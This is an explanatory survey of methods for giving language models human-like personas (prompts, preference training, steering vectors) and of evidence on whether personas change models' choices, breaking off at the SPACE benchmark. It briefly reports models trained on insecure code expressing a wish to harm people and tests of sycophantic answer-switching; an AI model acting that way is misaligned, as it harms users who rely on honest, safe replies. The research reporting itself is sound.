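# Giving language models human-like personas: methods, and whether the models' decisions change

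## What a fabricated persona is and what it is meant to change

A persona is a character that someone wants a language model to act as. Its description may be a single sentence, such as "You are a cautious investor", or a page of biography with a job, a home town and a list of opinions. Giving the model a persona is called persona induction, and it can be done through written instructions, extra training, or changes to the numbers the model computes as it runs. A fabricated persona is a character its author made up, whereas other personas are based on records of real people.

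Most people who build personas want to change the model's decisions as well as its voice. A behavioural tendency is a regular pattern in choices, such as avoiding risk, taking money now over more money later, sharing a windfall, or giving way to other people's opinions. A persona's target tendency is the one it is meant to change. For example, a thrifty saver persona is meant to change the model's patience, and a daredevil persona its willingness to take risks.

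### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". Written personas work in the same way. A description of a cautious investor makes the words such an investor would use more probable, and perhaps also the choices they would make.

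Developers first train a model to predict how documents in an enormous collection continue. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which only continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens the base model to an author. Suppose the text is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue it well, the model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. To make an assistant from a base model, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the model on many such dialogues to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

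Whoever deploys a model usually writes its persona in the system prompt, a block of text placed before the user's first message. The prompt states the model's job and the rules it should follow, and users often never see it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, separate this instruction from the persona itself, which they describe as a consistent set of tendencies across responses. The separation matters because a model can receive the instruction but show the tendencies only weakly, or only in some situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly defines a persona as whatever stays constant in one speaker across many documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, since persona and situation together predict what that person does.

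An assistant already has a character before anyone writes a system prompt. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many real people, fictional characters and machines, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". This account explains some otherwise odd results, such as why models trained to write insecure code in simple programming tasks went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into other people's software is probably malicious, so on this account the training shifted the Assistant towards a malicious character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds further evidence. After training on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct information about the Assistant, models showed some of those characters' traits when acting as the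 Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions, and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it produces text. They then looked for the main direction along which the roles differed. In all three models it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to evaluators, reviewers and analysts, and the default Assistant was almost at the far professional end. In Gemma 2 27B, whose base version is public, the main directions were nearly the same before post-training, which fits the idea that post-training selects a character from an existing range. However, conversations about a user's emotional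 troubles, or about whether AI has an inner life, moved the models away from the Assistant end even though no one had asked them to play a role.

A model's default character can persist when a prompt assigns it another role. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a system prompt that cast it as an economist. When a user asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. The researchers then added a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations, to push the model away from its default Assistant character. With the same prompt, it now said it was born in São Paulo. A persona prompt therefore has to override an existing character, and it is not unusual for a model to adopt the role only partly.

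### Traits, self-reports and behavioural tasks

Many personas use terms from personality psychology, whose most familiar scheme is the Big Five. Its traits are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and distress). Each trait is a scale, and a person can fall anywhere on it. A profile built from these traits can target a tendency without naming it. For example, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk-taker as someone high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three traits, and the description never mentions risk.

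One way to find out whether somebody takes risks is to ask them, and another is to observe what they do. A bank customer who ticks "comfortable with risk" on a form is giving a self-report. If the same customer gets a Christmas bonus, the choice to leave it in a savings account or put it all into one company's shares is behaviour.

Researchers use controlled versions of both. The Big Five Inventory is a standard self-report questionnaire in which people rate how well descriptions fit them. A behavioural task scores participants only on the choices they make. In the Columbia Card Task, for example, the participant decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose points, so turning over more cards means taking more risk. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted this task for language models.

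People's traits match their behaviour well enough that employers and banks use questionnaires. For a language model, this link needs separate proof. The model processes a questionnaire item and a card game as different texts to continue, and whatever makes "I love taking risks" more probable in one need not make a large number of cards more probable in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by adding the same steering vectors to four small open models while they filled in questionnaires and while they played risk games. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or from Big Five profiles clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but clearly shifted the choices in none of the 40 combinations with a game.

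### Why people build fabricated personas

One reason to give a model a persona is to make an assistant that decides as its user would. Software that books travel or manages savings for someone has to make trade-offs between cost and comfort, or between now and later, and people make these trade-offs differently. The obvious source of information about a user's preferences is their own history. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) presents a method in which a model reads a log of what a user did, groups the entries, and writes a persona for each group together with the entries that support it. The model found that one user followed tennis and baseball in particular. The method can only be as good as the log, which someone has to collect and keep.

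In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) suggest that future work use fabricated personas "instead of delving into personal lives". Somebody would still have to match a persona to each user, perhaps by letting the user pick from a short menu. The approach also assumes that a model's choices follow the persona, which did not hold for every model in their tests. GPT-4o chose less patiently when the prompt told it to be future-oriented.

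Simulated research participants go back further, to 2022. That August, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposed Turing Experiments. Turing's original test checks whether a machine can pass for one human. In a Turing Experiment, a model plays the participants in a human-subject study so that researchers can see which aspects of human behaviour it reproduces and which it distorts.

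A month later Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon samples". They took thousands of real respondents from American political surveys, turned each one's demographic answers into a first-person backstory, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete the survey from that backstory. The backstories described real people, so the personas were fabricated only in that a model answered for them. In one test, judges read short lists of words describing Republicans and Democrats and guessed whether a person had written each list. They guessed "human" for 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

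Economists took up the idea in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), which calls the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, after the rational *Homo economicus* of economic theory. One experiment reuses a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, which about 82% of the original respondents called unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 answered it under one-line political personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", with several sizes of price rise. Predictably, the left-wing personas objected and the right-wing ones were more tolerant. But in about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer, whereas 100 real conservatives would probably not all agree. Horton and colleagues recommend such simulations mainly for testing wordings and conditions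 cheaply before running a study on people. Their 2026 revision replaces the original GPT-3 results, which they call "woefully out-of-date".

Since then the practice has spread well beyond universities. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe synthetic survey respondents as commercial products that reached the market before there was enough evidence to judge them. Some newer evidence casts doubt on the idea that richer backstories make these simulated samples more accurate. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares many ways of setting up a silicon sample. The configurations that most often outperformed a sample of real people at predicting patterns in other people's data mostly used little or no demographic information.

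The remaining motive is variety. Simulations of markets, teams or negotiations need agents that differ, and copies of one model differ too little. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found this problem in a foraging game where moving further forward earns more but raises the chance of a predator attack. Without personas, risk preferences across copies of Llama-3.3-70B had little more than half the spread found among people. So they wrote personas that state an attitude towards risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. On a track of nine positions, the risk-averse agents then averaged 3.1, the risk-neutral agents 4.5 and the risk-seeking agents 7.2.

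### Sounding right, choosing differently, matching people

These uses run together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Does the model sound like the persona, in its wording and in how it describes itself?
2. Do its choices move when the persona changes?
3. Do its choices match those of real people in the same task?

Han and colleagues found that a persona can change how a model describes itself without detectably changing its behaviour. They prompted 12 post-trained models to be agreeable, and self-rated agreeableness on a questionnaire rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95). They also tested sycophancy by having each model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion and recording whether it switched. Agreeable people tend to conform more, so an agreeable persona should have made switching more common, but the coefficient was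 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A convincing self-description is therefore weak evidence that a persona has changed a model's choices, though the newest models tested date from 2025 and the numbers may not carry over to current ones.

A persona can also change a model's choices without making them humanlike. The risk personas of Okada and colleagues did change the agents' choices, as the positions on the track show. The researchers then paired the agents and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game in pairs. Both groups drifted towards their partners' choices, but among people the bolder partner moved more, while among agents the more cautious one did. People also moved towards a partner who had just moved towards them, and the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. Okada and colleagues tested a single model, and they note that the personas may have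 made its behaviour more rigid than a person's.

Responsiveness, the degree to which a model's choices move with the persona, does not reliably indicate human-likeness. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more strongly to personas matched American survey answers less closely. That version was also always the one with post-training, so responsiveness may not be the cause.

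How good a match has to be depends on the use. A simulation that only needs varied agents may need choices only to move in the intended direction. A survey pilot needs accurate group averages, and an assistant that stands in for one user needs to match that user's own choices, which is much harder. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared two models' answers with those of the actual participants. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual participant's answers.

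## Writing a persona into the prompt

The cheapest way to give a model a persona is to describe one in the prompt. Nothing inside the model changes, so anyone who can type to a model can do it, and deleting the text removes the persona. The author's main decision is what to describe. Most persona prompts describe a trait, a role, a demographic group, a life story, or an attitude and intention towards some kind of choice. These invented samples all aim at the same tendency, avoiding financial risk:

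| What the prompt describes | Invented sample |
|---|---|
| Trait | You are a very cautious person. |
| Role or identity | You are an insurance underwriter. |
| Demographic group | You are a 71-year-old widow from rural Ohio. |
| Life story | When you were twelve, your father lost the family shop over a bad loan. You have rented the same flat for twenty years and keep six months' wages in the bank. |
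| Attitude and intention | You think it is unwise to gamble with savings. When an investment could lose money, you intend to pick a safer one. |

### What each kind of description offers

A trait adjective states the tendency directly and is easy to reverse. Changing "cautious" to "daring" leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so researchers can compare two opposite personas on the same task. Adjectives can also affect what a model does. Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, gave a model 500 daily schedules that mixed work with breaks and meals, and had it choose the next task until every task was done. Each prompt opened with a line such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public". The order of the tasks changed in ways that fitted the trait. However, the model could not skip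 a task, so it gave nothing up by reordering them.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, argue that adjectives usually treat a trait as present or absent, whereas people have it to different degrees. Instead of adjectives, they built personas from the items and answer options of a Big Five questionnaire, then gave models short stories about risky and moral decisions. Personas in an expanded version of the questionnaire format came closest to reproducing the links between personality and decisions found in people, although models with safety training tended to give inflated "moral" ratings.

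Giving a model a role, such as underwriter, lets it draw on the many descriptions of that job in its training data, and a deployed assistant often needs a job description anyway. But a job is weak evidence of how someone makes their own decisions. An underwriter who is strict with the company's money may still bet on horses. Roles and names can also carry associations that the prompt's writer didn't intend. Huang and colleagues give the example of a persona called John Lin who keeps a pharmacy. A model may infer an ethnicity as well as an occupation from this description.

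Demographic labels suit simulated surveys because a researcher can copy the mix of ages, sexes and regions from a census. But the model then has to infer from a label such as "71 years old" how careful the person is, and it may well rely on a stereotype. This fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that their synthetic survey respondents gave answers much closer to those typical of a profile than to those of the actual person.

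A life story explains the tendency and gives the model facts to use when a conversation turns to the persona's past. It is also the hardest kind of description to test. If the persona in the sample refuses a loan, the reason could be the father's shop, the rented flat or the savings, and writing the opposite persona requires inventing another life story.

A statement of attitude and intention describes how the persona views a kind of choice and what it plans to do when one comes up. Of the five, it is closest to the behaviour the author wants, and therefore to a plain instruction. This is fine for an assistant that should decide as its user would. It is more of a problem in a simulation meant to discover how cautious people behave, because the prompt already contains part of the answer.

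### Grading a trait by degree

A prompt can also set the strength of a trait by qualifying its adjectives. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used this method to set a Big Five trait at any of nine levels. They extended a psychologist's list of 70 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", to 104 adjectives, and added the qualifiers that questionnaires use for degrees of agreement. For extraversion, level 1 uses the low adjectives with "extremely", level 2 with "very", level 3 with no qualifier and level 4 with "a bit". Level 5 uses "neither" the low adjective "nor" its opposite, and levels 6 to 9 use the high adjectives, going from "a bit" up to "extremely". A level 4 prompt includes "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent", and so on through the other low adjectives.

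The researchers paired every trait description with each of 50 short biographies, which came first and gave neutral details such as a liking for remodelling homes. With five traits at nine levels, this made 2,250 prompts. Under each prompt, a model rated itself on a 300-item questionnaire, with each item presented separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers counted the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

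In 11 of the 12 models tested, scores rose with the prompted level, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 (1 would mean that they always rise together). How far the scores rose varied much more between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's median extraversion score went from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, while that of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, went only from 2.32 to 3.10. Mistral's scores were in roughly the right order, but its most introverted and most extraverted personas would be hard to tell apart.

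Control weakened when the prompt set all five traits at once, each at one extreme or the other. In Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model of known size, the average distance between the low and high scores fell from 3.67 points to 2.53. In the smallest Flan-PaLM, the distance for agreeableness fell from 1.75 points to 0.64. At least in models of that generation, then, a full personality profile gives less control over a trait of interest than a prompt for that trait alone. Single-trait prompts also moved conscientiousness and neuroticism scores somewhat when they described other traits, though less than when they described those two.

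A questionnaire is an easy test for a persona made of adjectives, because its items often mean nearly the same as the words in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also had the largest model in each of four families write social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts. Software trained on real people's updates then estimated the writer's personality. The average rank correlation between prompted level and estimated trait was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the personas carry over into free writing. But writing a status update involves no trade-off, so the result concerns how a model sounds. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, likewise refers to the "style" in which models respond.

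Some traits are easier to add than others. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the traits that models expressed in dialogue, with and without a trait named in the prompt. Naming openness or neuroticism clearly raised the expressed trait, while naming conscientiousness or agreeableness had less effect. Assistants are usually diligent and polite already, which may leave little room for an increase.

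Trait adjectives are also hard to use for changing a particular kind of choice, because the words may not mean what the prompt writer needs. In Serapio-García and colleagues' list, "patient" is the opposite of "irritable" and describes a calm temper, which has little to do with waiting a year for a larger payment. "Generous" does refer to giving, but it is one of about ten adjectives for high agreeableness, along with "humble", "honest" and "trustful". A persona that uses the whole set may share more money but may also be more gullible.

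### Tying the persona to a behaviour

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to predict what people do. In *Theory of planned behavior*, Ajzen (1991) traces an action back to an intention, and the intention back to three kinds of belief:

- **Attitude** is how favourably the person judges the action.
- **Subjective norm** is the social pressure they feel to do it or not to do it.
- **Perceived behavioural control** is how easy or difficult they expect it to be.

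People are more likely to intend to buy shares if they consider shares a good investment, if their friends approve, and if they feel able to open an account and choose a fund. This last factor, perceived control, also affects whether they act on the intention. In Ajzen's example, if two people intend equally strongly to learn to ski, the more confident one is more likely to keep at it. In *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, Hagger and Hamilton (2025) report from 39 tests across ten health behaviours that people who felt more in control acted on their intentions more reliably.

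According to the theory, personality affects behaviour through these beliefs. Conscientiousness makes exercise seem worthwhile, so a conscientious person is more likely to intend to exercise, and therefore to do it. A persona that states an intention is one step from the behaviour, while one that describes only a trait is three steps away and relies on the model to fill in the belief and the intention.

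Ajzen also requires the question about intention to match the behaviour in target, action, context and time. To predict who will donate money to the Red Cross, a researcher should ask about the intention to donate money to the Red Cross. Asking about donating money in general, or about helping the Red Cross, is too broad. Hagger and Hamilton note that individual studies support the rule but that no meta-analysis had yet tested it.

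Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), who use the theory to write questionnaires for models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, put the correlation between people's intentions and their behaviour at about 0.47. For broad personality traits, the correlation with behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis, reports a similar correlation of 0.45 for intentions. These figures support writing personas about behaviour, but only indirectly. The studies measured intentions that people already had, so they don't show whether a model will act on an intention written into its prompt.

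### Eight risk personas in a foraging game

Okada and colleagues tested this with the foraging game described earlier, in which moving further forward earns more points but makes an attack more likely. A safe round at location $x$ earns $x^2$ points, so location 1 earns 1 point and location 9 earns 81, while an attack subtracts 10 points at any location. One of the two predators is more dangerous than the other, and agents have to learn the odds from experience.

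The researchers wrote eight personas. Most pair an attitude towards risk with an intention that begins "When a choice involves risk, you". None mentions foraging, locations or predators, so a model has to infer what "the bolder option" is in this game. Fifty agents, all copies of Llama-3.3-70B, played 120 rounds alone under each persona, which served as the system prompt. Every round, the agent also received the rules and a table of all its previous rounds, and had to reply with a single number, without reasoning first.

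Averages alone would mix up willingness to take risks with how fast an agent learns. The researchers therefore fitted a small model of decision-making to each agent's choices. It scores a location as

$$Q(x) = V(x)\,r(x)^{\theta} - (1 - V(x))\,10^{\theta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $V(x)$ is the agent's current estimate of the chance of a safe round there. The estimate changes after every outcome. Locations with higher scores are more likely choices. The exponent $\theta$ (theta) is the risk parameter: 1 is neutral, lower values are cautious and higher values are bold. To see how it works, compare location 9 with location 5, which pays 25 points. The prize at location 9 is 3.2 times as large. At a theta of 0.33 it counts as only 1.5 times as large, which hardly justifies the extra danger, and at 1.40 it counts as more than five times as large. At zero all rewards count the same, and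 only safety matters.

This is what the eight personas produced, from the most cautious choices to the boldest:

| Gist of the persona | Fitted theta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe, sure option | 0.00 | Dropped |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans towards the safer option | 0.00 | Dropped |
| The best choice has the highest average payoff; intends to weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | Kept as "averse" |
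| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward clearly justifies it | 0.57 | Dropped |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally; no strong intention | 0.70 | Kept as "neutral" |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile and manageable; leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 | Kept as "risky" |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; intends to lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 | Dropped |
| Risks are worthwhile for a larger reward; intends to go for the bold option | 1.46 | Dropped |

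All 100 agents with the two plainly cautious personas chose location 1 in every round, whatever happened. These personas shifted the agents' choices a lot, but they left no variation in behavior to study, because the agents did not respond to the predators or differ from one another. The mild wording, "lean toward the safer option", had just as extreme an effect as the strong wording.

The persona that Okada and colleagues kept as "averse" describes someone who wants the highest average payoff, not a cautious person. An agent that followed it exactly would have a theta of 1. The agents given this persona did fit the label, since they were more cautious than those whose persona had no strong intention either way. A careful reader of the two texts would probably have ranked them in the opposite order of caution.

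The three personas that remained are well separated, and they lie on both sides of the 0.74 that the same method gives for the human players. The agents in the main experiment had these personas, and in the second half of their solo rounds they played as follows:

| Players | Mean location (1–9) | Points per round | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse persona | 3.11 | 7.70 | 15% |
| Neutral persona | 4.45 | 12.09 | 27% |
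| Risky persona | 7.18 | 14.68 | 58% |
| No persona | 4.26 | 11.62 | 24% |
| People | 4.94 | 11.40 | 33% |

The agents whose persona valued the highest average payoff earned the least. The persona text evidently changed how far forward they went without making them better at achieving that goal.

The personas also made the sample more varied than the unprompted model's, but the variation did not quite match that among people. Agents with the same persona resembled each other more than people do. The standard deviation of their mean locations was between 0.52 and 0.88, compared with 1.36 among people. Together, the agents formed three clusters, whereas a human sample would be spread more evenly.

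In a smaller pilot, Okada and colleagues compared three ways of writing a five-step ladder of risk personas, with ten agents on each step. The theory-based ladder used attitudes and intentions, another used direct labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and the third used Big Five statements. The Big Five ladder covered only 0.07 to 0.92, so even its most risk-tolerant persona was slightly more cautious than neutral. Attitudes and intentions covered 0.00 to 1.34, and direct labels did equally well, covering 0.00 to 1.35. Okada and colleagues chose the theory-based version because it also specifies what the agent intends to do. Their data support naming the tendency rather than describing a general personality, but don't show that an attitude and an intention work better than a plain label.

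### The same agents in pairs

The researchers then formed 400 pairs of agents, 100 for each of four combinations: risky with risky, risky with neutral, risky with averse, and averse with neutral. For 60 rounds, each agent predicted its partner's choice and then made its own. The pair ended up at the midpoint between their two choices. Rewards and losses were double the usual size, but the partners split them equally, so each got the same amount as in solo play at that location.

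Both people and agents compromised with their partners, but the bolder partner moved more among people (0.54 of a location on average, against 0.34 for the more cautious one), while the more cautious partner moved more among agents (0.67 against 0.36). Going forward tends to earn more points in this game, so a cautious agent that follows a bold partner also earns more. Pairing raised agents' earnings by 2.44 points per round and people's by 1.44. Some of the agents' apparent compromise may therefore be agents learning a better strategy from their partners.

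The agents resemble people even less in how they respond from round to round. For each location a person was ahead of their partner, they moved back 0.37 of a location in the next round, while an agent moved back 0.08. For each location a partner had just moved closer, people moved about 0.15 of a location towards the partner in return, and agents moved a negligible 0.02.

Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's expected choice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the partner) to 1 (following them completely). People averaged 0.34 and agents 0.21, but the agents' average depended heavily on which personas met. It was 0.39 when averse met neutral, slightly above the human average, and 0.00 when risky met neutral. The personas mention only risk, yet they seem to have affected how agents treated a partner. One possible reason is that the persona stays in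 the prompt, so an agent that reads in every round that it leans towards the bolder option always has a reason not to step back.

After each round, the players divided the credit for a reward or the blame for an attack. People claimed more credit than blame, and the difference was largest for the safer player in a pair, who took 47% of the credit but only 30% of the blame. Agents had a weaker version of this bias, which came from the riskier partner, while the safer agent took 43% of both credit and blame. In 74% of rounds, the agents split responsibility equally. People who gave more weight to their partner showed less of the bias. This link was weaker among agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners.

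The comparison with people is imperfect. The experimenters chose which personas to pair, so paired agents started 2.3 locations apart on average, compared with 1.7 for people. Nearly a third of the risky–averse data had no counterpart in the human sample. These differences could explain some of the gap in how far partners moved. They are less likely to explain the agents' lack of reciprocity, since people adjusted to their partners' moves and agents hardly did.

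### A procedure for writing persona prompts

The foraging study suggests a way of working that applies to other tendencies too:

1. **Write several strengths.** Name the kind of choice the persona should affect, and write five to eight versions that run from one pole to the other. Put several near the middle, because even mild wording can push a model to an extreme. Keep the rest of the prompt the same, and include a condition with no persona.
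2. **Calibrate on choices.** Run every version many times through a behavioural task that the text does not mention, using the model that will have the persona later. Okada and colleagues used 50 agents per version. A questionnaire will not do here, since a model can describe itself as cautious and still choose as before.
3. **Look at the spread as well as the average.** Discard any version under which all runs make the same choice regardless of what happens.
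4. **Keep the versions that separate.** If two versions lead to the same choices, one is enough. If the results will be compared with people's, the remaining versions should fall on both sides of the human average. Name each one after the choices it produced, which may not be the ones its wording suggests.
5. **Freeze the wording.** Record the exact text, the model version and the settings, and change nothing during the experiment. Small rewordings can alter choices, so an edited persona needs a new calibration. The final test should use a different task, because personas picked for separating choices in one game will naturally separate them in that game again.

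## Training or steering a persona into the model

People with access to a model's internals have two alternatives to a persona prompt. Training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns text into a prediction, so that the model acts as the persona without any instruction. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and changes the model's activations while it writes.

### Training on pairs of replies

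The simplest kind of training collects replies that the persona would give and makes the model more likely to produce them. Preference training adds a counterexample to each. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a "chosen" reply to encourage and a "rejected" reply to discourage. This invented pair would suit a cautious investor:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I have inherited $20,000. What should I do with it? |
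| Chosen reply | Put six months' expenses in a savings account, then spread the rest over several low-cost funds. |
| Rejected reply | Pick two or three young companies you believe in and put all of it into their shares. |

Swapping the two replies turns this into a pair for a daring investor, so one dataset can produce both personas for an opposite-pole comparison. Either people or a model can write the replies. *FATE-5* (2026) starts from 200 random Big Five profiles, generates five candidate replies for each, has a larger model score them, and uses the scores to choose the preferred replies.

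Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model. For one pair, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

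where $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply the probability $\pi$, and the frozen copy gives it $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5. The developer sets $\beta$ in advance.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the ratio between them grows fourfold. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss then falls to 0.22. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, and the ratio would have to grow about a millionfold for the loss to reach 0.22. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the original. A millionfold change can come from modest changes in the probability of each word, because the probability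 of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so training can reduce it by making the daring advice less likely while leaving the cautious advice about as likely as before.

Training every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often train a low-rank adapter instead. Much of a model consists of large grids of weights, and a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains almost 17 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the grid and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin grids, for example one of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, which together contain about 262,000 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the original. The shared dimension, here 32, is the rank. Developers can store the adapter as a separate file and attach it when needed, or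 merge it into the weights permanently.

### Steering with a difference of averages

A steering vector comes from comparing activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) showed how to produce one automatically from a written description of a trait, and called the result a persona vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write one instruction to show the trait and another to show its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
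2. Record the activations at one of the model's layers, the stages through which it processes text in sequence, and average them over each reply.
3. Average these results within each group of replies, and subtract one group average from the other.
4. Remove the instructions, and add a multiple of the difference at the same layer whenever the model writes.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula for the vector at layer $\ell$:

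$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

$D^+$ is the set of replies that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set that does not, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over reply $x$. Steering replaces each activation $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This changes the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer takes as input and adds its own results to, so later layers compute from the shifted numbers.

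Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two cautious replies have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two daring ones have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so the vector for caution is (3, −1). If the model is at (2, 2) while answering a new question, the dose has these effects:

| Dose | New activation | Position |
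|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3) | Further towards the daring side |
| 0 | (2, 2) | Unchanged |
| 1 | (5, 1) | Close to the cautious average |
| 3 | (11, −1) | Far from every example |

A negative dose suppresses a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers could use this to correct traits a model picked up by accident during training. A very large dose pushes the activations to values the model rarely or never produces on its own, and its text can become incoherent.

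The subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the cautious replies are also longer, the vector will partly encode length. Adding more examples reduces random differences but doesn't remove this bias.

Doses are hard to compare between layers and models because the activations differ in size. To make them comparable, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measure the dose in units of half the distance between the two group averages. In the toy example, one unit is (1.5, −0.5), the step from the midpoint between the groups, (3.5, 2.5), to the cautious average. They then raise the dose until the text stops being fluent. With arbitrary units, the best dose could be thousands of units, so a search over a few small values might miss it.

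Steering a model more strongly can weaken the persona. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The traits usually became more visible up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Steering vectors built from more examples remained usable at higher strengths. But a large difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict good steering (correlation −0.05), so a developer has to test a vector to know whether it works. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between models. Steering changed a Ministral model's traits more than Llama 3 8B's, but the Ministral model's text was occasionally less fluent.

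Steering may also add little when a model already shows the trait. Zeng and colleagues tested steering on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and had a model rate the written replies from 0 to 100. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already strong without steering and hardly rose with it. The same was true of patience and gentleness in replies to schoolchildren. Of 19 general traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, and exaggeration responded most in both. Someone who wants contrasting personas may therefore get a larger change by steering toward the opposite of a trait the model already shows.

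These ratings measure the model's writing, so its choices have to be tested separately. Kocielnik and colleagues used risk games and found no clear effect of steering. For a steering vector aimed at altruism, economic games would be a suitable test.

### Thinking and feeling in the SPACE benchmark

Preference training raises the same problem, since the pairs usually contain written replies rather than moves in a game. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of this training carry over to choices. Their benchmark, SPACE, uses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people by four either-or preferences. One is between "thinking", which emphasises logic and consistency, and "feeling", which emphasises personal values and other people.

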